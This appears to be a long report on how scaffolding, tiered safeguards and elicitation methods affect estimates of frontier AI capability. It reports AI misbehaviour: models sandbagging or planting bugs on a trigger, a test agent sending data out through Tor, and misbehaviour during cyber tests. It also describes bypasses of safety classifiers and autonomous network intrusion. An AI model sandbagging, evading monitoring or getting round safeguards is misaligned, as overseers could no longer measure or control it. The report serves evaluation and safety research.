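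### The same model on two set-ups

Scaffolding had a far larger effect on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. After OpenAI objected in July, ARC Prize began to report scores for two set-ups. The standard set-up gives every company's model the same minimal software and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up uses the features a provider has built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve private reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both set-ups in September, with these scores and total costs.

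| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapted set-up performed better at every level of effort and also cost less to run, because the model no longer had to work out the same game over and over. In the 2023 estimates, by contrast, better performance often meant higher running costs.

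A later OpenAI model showed the same pattern in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on the adapted one, the first perfect score by any model, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, scoring 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of models and their scores, gives only the 100 per cent score for GPT-6.2 Astra and does not mention the set-up. Readers of the list alone would not know that nearly 30 points depended on software around the model.

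ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it wants to compare models fairly. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI first published its higher scores, ARC Prize replied that official results leave out settings specific to one provider. That is a good reason when ranking models, but a poor one when finding out what someone could do with a model, since a user can choose the best software available. OpenAI also said that the two settings were already on in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The standard test therefore left out settings that ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol already had, and would have been too weak even for a configuration review.

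METR's months of work on scaffolding added 8 points to GPT-4's score, while changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained the newer model to use its earlier reasoning, which the official software deleted, whereas GPT-4 had no private reasoning to delete. Testers can expect the largest gains for the least effort where the test setup leaves out something the model learned to rely on.

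### Performance against budget

Testers can also keep the software fixed and increase the computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on an early version of its benchmark, which used visual puzzles instead of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares runs with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. The larger run used 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent. This roughly halved the failures, but few users would have paid for that much computation.

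Scores usually level off as reasoning time grows, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Such a plateau can come from the configuration rather than the model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Its standard scores were flattening out at around 60 per cent, while the same weights scored above 96 per cent on the adapted set-up with no extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also drew this contrast. A tester who had only raised the reasoning effort would have missed more than a third of the available score.

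A large budget is not always necessary either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that was built on an open-weight model with 176 billion weights and ran without internet access. It scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in nine hours on a single graphics card, and 87.22 per cent on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles in twelve hours on four cards. For the puzzles, several agents wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspected and revised their solutions. For the games, each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code.

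In addition to using scaffolding, Frieder compressed the model heavily to fit the hardware, and one of the two final entries in each contest used weights that had undergone further reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to many complementary choices and finds no single component that explains it. This is a problem for a reviewer who tests enhancements one at a time, because each may add little alone but a great deal in combination.

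### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If better models can do without elaborate software, the gap between a bare model and a scaffolded one might close by itself. The best evidence for this comes from the video game Pokémon FireRed, which earlier Claude models struggled to play even with extra software to help them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, finished it from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. Faisal reports that scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up also rose, from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 by November.

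However, FireRed is a weak test of the general claim. The game dates from 2004 and players have written about it at length, so a model may know the maps and goals before it starts. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that are new to the model. Strands Agents, which makes scaffolding software, points out that Fable 5 failed to complete every puzzle there. Its team ran Claude Opus 5, which it describes as the weaker model, with that software. Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95 per cent, compared with 30.16 per cent in ARC Prize's listing.

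Some aids help strong models more than weak ones. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. A model has to write useful notes and consult them at the right time, and a weak one may do neither. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports a similar pattern in models that played a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. A tester who compared one attempt with ten on older models would have seen little difference, and could easily have concluded that repeated play was not worth testing.

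The gap on ARC-AGI-3 narrowed partly because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. The adapted set-up added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's, which took the newer model to that limit. On a fixed task, the gap has to close once the bare model becomes good enough, and this is probably what happened on FireRed. The evidence, most of it from games, suggests that the gap opens again on harder tasks.

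Scaffolding is also changing. In METR's experiment, people wrote the tools and chose the prompts, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finders and planners during play, given only a place to run code. An outsider needs much less skill to get scaffolded performance from a model that can do this, and a test that doesn't give the model a place to run code will underestimate what that outsider can achieve.

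## Unlocking by permission: one model offered with different safeguards

A developer can also unlock an ability by giving a customer permission to use it. With access tiers, the developer runs the same weights for everyone but blocks some abilities for all users except those it has approved. Unlocking these abilities takes no extra training, software or computation, because the model already has them.

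On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model with the same weights. They cost the same to use and differed only in their safeguards and in who had access.

### How Fable 5 blocked requests

Fable 5 had new safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. For cybersecurity, a detector called a probe read the model's internal activity in every conversation. It passed anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the two together determined whether to block the conversation.

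In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered in Fable's place, and the app notified the user of the switch. Customers using the API got a refusal unless they had asked for the same fallback. According to early figures from Anthropic, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback.

Much security work is equally useful to attackers and defenders, so a classifier will always get some cases wrong. Anthropic chose to err on the side of caution, setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless and allow only those that looked clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", but "blocking buffer" is clearer because evaluators use "safety margin" for the gap they leave between a model's measured ability and the danger threshold. Fable's blocking buffer was larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

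After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. It included ransomware and other malware, which they were meant to block outright. They were also meant to block attack techniques that security professionals use in authorised tests, until Anthropic had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. Lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, fell largely within the buffer, so a large fraction of it was blocked and some got through. The classifiers were meant to allow ordinary debugging and patching.

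Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity blocks for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software. It also planned a biology programme for selected researchers. This would remove the model's biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity blocks, so approval for one dangerous subject did not give access to the other.

For blocked requests, the difference between the tiers is roughly the difference between Mythos 5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and it depends heavily on the task. In a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. When the task was only to reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 per cent.

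Anthropic also changed the configuration soon after launch. By 11 June, it had replaced the original safeguard on frontier AI development with one that triggered a fallback to Opus, and had revised the system card to match.

### Which tests were of the model and which of the configuration

Anthropic chose between testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 according to the question, and used other versions as well.

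| What Anthropic tested | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Ability in cybersecurity | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Whether the classifiers stop cybersecurity tasks | Fable 5, set to block instead of falling back, with no attempts to evade the blocks |
| Help with known biological weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests relevant to new biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 |
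| Alignment | Mainly Mythos 5, with the result carried over to Fable 5 |
| Refusal of harmful requests in general | Both |
| Resistance to bypasses | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example by not deceiving users and not helping them misuse it. Anthropic measured this on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is sound for the requests Fable answers itself, but Opus 4.8 answers the others, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's overall behaviour will be a mixture of the two models'. The mixture probably matters little, since Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar alignment results. Testing either model alone could still miss a problem caused by switching between them during a task. Anthropic did run some investigations of Fable with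 its safeguards on, which could catch this.

Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity capability scores for Fable in the system card. It reasoned that because the classifiers fired consistently on these tests, Fable would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into an attack, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic similarly reported in the launch announcement that Fable made no progress on cybersecurity tasks when its safeguards blocked responses. Nobody in those tests was trying to get past the safeguards, so the results are good evidence about users who ask openly for help with an attack, but no evidence about users who disguise the request.

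Anthropic tested disguised requests separately, and much of this testing was not on Fable. According to the launch announcement, contestants in a public competition spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, according to the system card. They made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded at two of the simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants had no access to the programming interface, so they could not automate their attacks as a real attacker might.

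Britain's AI Security Institute had more success against the final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking. They extended it to tasks with several steps in about two more days, but it worked only some of the time and could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute warned that the time taken was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, because its methods were new to this setting. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to attack a flaw in Firefox after five days of adapting a method developed against an earlier version.

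Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, which gives a rough idea of the effort needed to unlock the ability without permission. That is more than most people could manage, but a criminal group or a government could easily do it. Anthropic also judged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

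In the biology tests, Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions. Anthropic also did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested both configurations on harmful requests covering its whole usage policy and found almost no difference. Without hidden instructions, Fable responded safely to 96.94 per cent and Mythos to 97.09 per cent, a gap within the margin of error. The new classifiers covered only a few subjects, so they had little effect on such a broad test. Adding the hidden instructions from Anthropic's chat service raised Fable's figure to 98.51 per cent. Anthropic describes the Fable results as a snapshot from early June, since it updates those instructions and the classifiers on a different schedule from the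 models.

### Why outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5

Most outside testers could use only Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they handled the questions that the model refused or passed to Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, counted Opus's fallback answers as part of Fable's performance. Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly science questions, and still came first. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable twice, once with the fallback answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall index score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but it lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, moving it from second place to 94th. An overall average can therefore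 hide how much a safeguard lowers performance in one subject.

Fable refused about 35 per cent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The software recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

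The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests for a different reason. Anthropic required all users of Fable to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days to help detect misuse, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private test questions.

The article concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly, and that any score with the classifiers on could go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusted them. A blended score is still useful to a customer if it is dated, because it measures what the customer would get, but it is a poor guide to latent capability. Counting refusals as failures makes the ability look absent, while counting the fallback answers measures a different model. To measure the blocked abilities properly, a tester needed access to Mythos 5 or something close to it, which only Anthropic could grant. The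 AI Security Institute received early versions of Mythos 5 and found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a small company network in six of ten attempts.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 was available for less than four days before the United States government intervened. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had raised no objection when the company gave it advance notice of the launch (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had also set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release.

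In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

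Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat".

The written directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that messaged Fable about once a minute,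 recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Export rules for equipment sometimes make allowances for functions that are switched off, but the directive restricted Fable and Mythos alike.

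### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Officials were reportedly concerned that the bypass gave the public access to dangerous hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had described as too risky for general release. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed Mythos. Any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

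David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had told Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. According to the privacy association IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said that the government had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for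 Mythos, and told officials only afterwards. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If these reports are right, the dispute was about the approved tier as well as the public one, which would help explain why the directive covered both.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws found with the bypass were minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them too. The company argued that no developer could yet make safeguards that nobody could bypass, and that it had said so at the launch. It aimed to make bypasses narrow or expensive, and to detect misuse quickly. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. Anthropic accepted that the government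 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only work in the blocking buffer, which the classifiers stop even though it is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents.

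Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the report did little to help an attacker, but weaker evidence about how much further the same method could have gone. Fable had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, whereas a less capable model that finds the same flaw has no greater ability to unlock. The AI Security Institute had already extended a different bypass from single questions to multi-step tasks in about two days. The officials therefore had some reason to treat a small gap in the safeguards as a possible route to the model's full abilities. But this reasoning would apply to any safeguarded model of similar power, since every known safeguard can be bypassed to some extent, and it doesn't establish how small a gap would be acceptable.

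Much of the evidence never became public. The directive gave no specific details of the government's concern, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The public knows about Amazon's report only through Anthropic, unnamed officials and the few others who have read it. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Albergotti could not establish which group had supposedly gained access to Mythos, or how. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government had evidence of a more serious problem than the one Anthropic described.

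### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but the first round of talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The version with fewer safeguards returned before the public one. This order makes sense if the government was judging each configuration by who could use it as well as by what it blocked, since it could check a list of institutions but not the general public.

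The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad, still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report, and said it did so in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government restricted the model, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

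Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out Anthropic's commitments in a letter seen by Reuters (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

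Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would tell the government about significant bypasses and share the new safeguards it built in response. These promises cover both the model and its configuration, and they continue after release, when the configuration is most likely to change.

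The dispute also led Anthropic to draft a scale for rating the severity of a bypass, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels. A bypass is scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. If it scores zero on the first of these, it gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably have got that rating.

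The first score depends on what other tools can currently do. Anthropic describes a bypass that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the bypass would have been severe. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. This is a sensible way to measure the harm from a particular answer, but a low score does not rule out a related bypass that goes further. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a rating but never lower it.

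### Later tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic later used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also shared one underlying model. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5 had been meant for partners abroad as well.

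Because every tier uses the same weights, a finding about those weights applies to all of them. With the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The cybersecurity classifiers may not reduce this risk, because they screen for misuse by the customer, and the model can misbehave during a legitimate task.

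OpenAI also has a trusted-access scheme for cybersecurity, which gives unrestricted use of its most capable hacking models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI at first restricted access to the whole model. In June, at the government's request, it delayed the full public launch and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. This avoided relying on classifiers to contain the model's abilities, but it also kept the public from using the model for ordinary work, which Fable's safeguards had mostly allowed.

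Outside testers can also get less access to the unblocked model. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute the 5.1 models to test before release, eWeek reported. The institute could still test them afterward, but by then it would be too late for Anthropic to fix a weakness before the public had access. In testing before Fable 5's launch, the institute found its first way past the safeguards within a few hours.

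## How evaluators estimate what could be unlocked

To estimate a model's attainable capability, evaluators first have to decide who might try to unlock it. A student with a chat account, a criminal group with programming access and a state that has stolen the weights could get very different results from the same model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how member companies test for dangerous abilities. It advises evaluators to work out how much effort likely attackers would make and which techniques they could use, and then match that effort. Evaluators would use easily available tools and well-known tricks for getting around refusals to match an unskilled attacker, and remove the safety restrictions altogether to match a sophisticated one.

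### Getting the best score

Developers keep helpful-only (or "low-refusal") versions of their models for testing, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. The test version should otherwise be the same as the release version, or very close to it. Some developers are trying to test an earlier snapshot and then check automatically that later training has not changed the model much, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these checks reliable.

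Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also switches off developers' cybersecurity classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. In some tests, AISI also gives the model access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. Internet access carries a risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff traced the problem to an AI agent's test run.

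With the safeguards off, testers try to raise the model's score through better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. If the model still fails, they need to know why, because a failure is reassuring only if it comes from a real limit in the model's abilities. A failure caused by a badly worded prompt or a broken tool is not evidence of safety, since an attacker would quickly fix either one.

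Testers also need to know whether more effort would have raised the score. For one simulated attack on a company network, AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed, out of 32, against the number of tokens it used, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the highest score is not the model's limit. Long runs are expensive, so testers often have the least data for this end of the curve. For three older models, AISI made 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only 5 of up to 100 million.

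A published score is hard to interpret without details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these details is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a model through a programming interface, along with a fine-tuning service. The developer is worried about a criminal group that has good programmers and $50,000 but no access to the model's weights. The test consists of 400 hacking tasks, and the developer has set the danger threshold at 50 per cent. The figures are invented.

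| Invented step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model as offered, with safeguards | 9% |
| Safeguards off | 24% |
| Scaffolding and tools added | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on practice tasks added | 38% |
| Allowance for the group's larger budget per target | 42% |
| Allowance for sampling error | 46% |
| Safety margin for six months of better methods | 50.5% |

The first four rows are measurements. The testers checked the effect of effort by running the fine-tuned model with $10, $100 and $1,000 of computation per task, and it scored 30, 34 and 38 per cent. Each tenfold increase added 4 points, with no sign of levelling off. The group could spend $10,000 on a target it cared about, so the testers added another 4 points to their estimate.

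Chance also affects the score, because a different set of 400 tasks would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 400), or about 2.4 points. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives the usual one-sided 95 per cent allowance of 4 points.

The safety margin depends on how much the developer expects the model to improve before the next test, which it plans to run in six months. The developer estimates that better methods will improve the model each year as much as quadrupling its training computation would, so six months of improvement would be equivalent to doubling it. On this test, ten times as much training computation has typically added 15 points, so a doubling should add 15 × log₁₀(2), or about 4.5 points.

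The final estimate is just over the threshold, although the product as offered scored only 9 per cent and no measured score was above 38 per cent. The developer therefore can't claim that the model will be too weak to be dangerous for the next six months. It could make that claim for five months, because the estimate doesn't reach 50 per cent until slightly later. Otherwise, it has to either show that its safeguards would keep the group out or delay the release.

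The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If extra computation stopped helping at $1,000 per task, the final estimate would be 46.5 per cent and the model would pass. An outsider who saw only the verdict could not tell how close the decision was.

### The Zero Energy test

In a test published on 1 December 2026, AISI measured what models could do with their safeguards off but did not try to estimate an upper limit. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

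Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation and expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, for a median of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, for a median of $429. An unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run. Both models did original security research, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

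These results are strong evidence that the Astra models have the ability. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78 per cent, since 0.78¹² is roughly 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

The low cost also matters for estimating attainable capability. If an attacker can break into a network like this for a few hundred dollars once the safeguards are off, nearly all the expense of an attack lies in getting past the safeguards or obtaining approved access. The test did not measure that expense. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

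The set-up also limits how far the result applies to real networks. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have avoided detection. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI said they in effect started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

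Other conditions may have held the models back. For example, AISI kept internet access off throughout, though a real attacker would have had it. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought the models could probably do more.

### When a test can set an upper limit

A reviewer who wants to approve a release because the model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on the harm it could do. Redwood Research describes when a test can provide one. The testers choose a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model could secretly insert into a company's code in a month. They build a safer task that resembles the harmful one, get the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate from the result to the harm. If the testers are at least as good as attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, attackers should do no better than they did.

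Whether the testers are good enough depends on how much labour and skill they have. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists likely to try, and its members are probably more skilled. The team is less capable than the whole open-source community, but it can use anything the community publishes, as the terrorists can. The same team would be a much less convincing stand-in for a state's hacking agency. Time matters too, because a skilled team with three weeks before a launch may find less than a weaker one with a year.

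The argument also requires the deployment to stay fixed. If someone publishes a better fine-tuning method in September, a test from June can't show what attackers will achieve with it, however good the testers were. The developer of a hosted service can treat the changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones, repeating the test as methods improve and restricting access if the score indicates a dangerous capability. This works as long as the weights remain secure on the developer's servers.

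Publishing the weights breaks this condition. The testers would have to match everyone who might ever work on the model, including people using methods not yet invented. Redwood doubts that a developer could find a substitute for the entire machine-learning research community. The developer can still repeat its tests, but it can't withdraw the model if the results get worse. In the invented example, two years of improvement at the same rate would be equivalent to 16 times as much training computation. That would add 18 points instead of 4.5 and raise the estimate to 64 per cent, even for a group with no more money or skill.

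OpenAI's researchers were probably at least as capable as the attackers they imagined in their worst-case test of gpt-oss, so their results were reasonable evidence about what such attackers could do in August 2025. The results are much weaker evidence about what people will do with the same weights in 2028.

### Forecasting later enhancements

A developer that can't rely on repeated tests has to forecast. Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements grows. The invented example used such a growth rate to convert six months into extra training computation, and then into points. Eli and Joel argue that any risk assessment of an open release, theft or leak should allow for this growth. But they call their estimates very rough and conclude that there is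 not yet enough data to forecast well.

Nobody knows how well different enhancements combine. Suppose two of them each have a gain of 5. If they fix the same weakness, using both may give a gain of little more than 5, but if they fix different weaknesses, the gains could multiply to 25. In the invented example, the score would rise by about 10 points in the first case and 21 in the second. Eli and Joel want experiments on how enhancements combine, and tests on dangerous tasks instead of averages across ordinary benchmarks.

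A smooth trend averaged over earlier models would also fail to predict sudden improvements, such as the tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a new model is only slightly better than the last, evaluators may be able to use previous assessments to estimate the gain from enhancements. For a larger improvement, it recommends more experiments. Using past gains avoids the doubtful conversion through training computation, but it assumes that the new model will respond to enhancements as the old one did. Stronger models can sometimes use aids that weaker ones can't, as Claude Fable 5 did with its notes, and then the estimate will be too low.

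None of these methods is precise enough to justify a small buffer. They are more useful for deciding when an evaluation result should expire. The Frontier Model Forum recommends having results expire instead of, or in addition to, leaving a buffer.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All these estimates assume that the model does not deliberately underperform, or sandbag, during the test. A model that sandbags can lower its measured score by any amount, so no ordinary safety margin would cover the difference.

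Testing a low-refusal version helps only partly. Redwood Research distinguishes underperformance across many tasks from underperformance limited to a few. Training a model to be helpful should remove a general reluctance to do harm, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks. It may not affect a model that underperforms only on the most important tasks, because those tasks may never come up in training. The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues supports this concern, since training the two sandbagging models not to refuse produced no improvement.

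Prompting worked no better. The testers in that game tried sixteen unusual system prompts, including Bible verses, which often raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. The other team had also made Yew, a small honest model, look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes as signs of deception.

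Fine-tuning on the tested task has a much better record. Jang and colleagues trained a model to write code with subtle bugs whenever it saw a reference to AISI's testing software. The model passed about 65 per cent of the checks on its code without the reference and about 20 per cent with it. Reinforcement learning could not restore the performance of the most thoroughly trained version, but supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored it in about 100 steps. This suggests that testers may not need demonstrations as good as the model's own best work, although the smaller model was still good enough to supply correct solutions.

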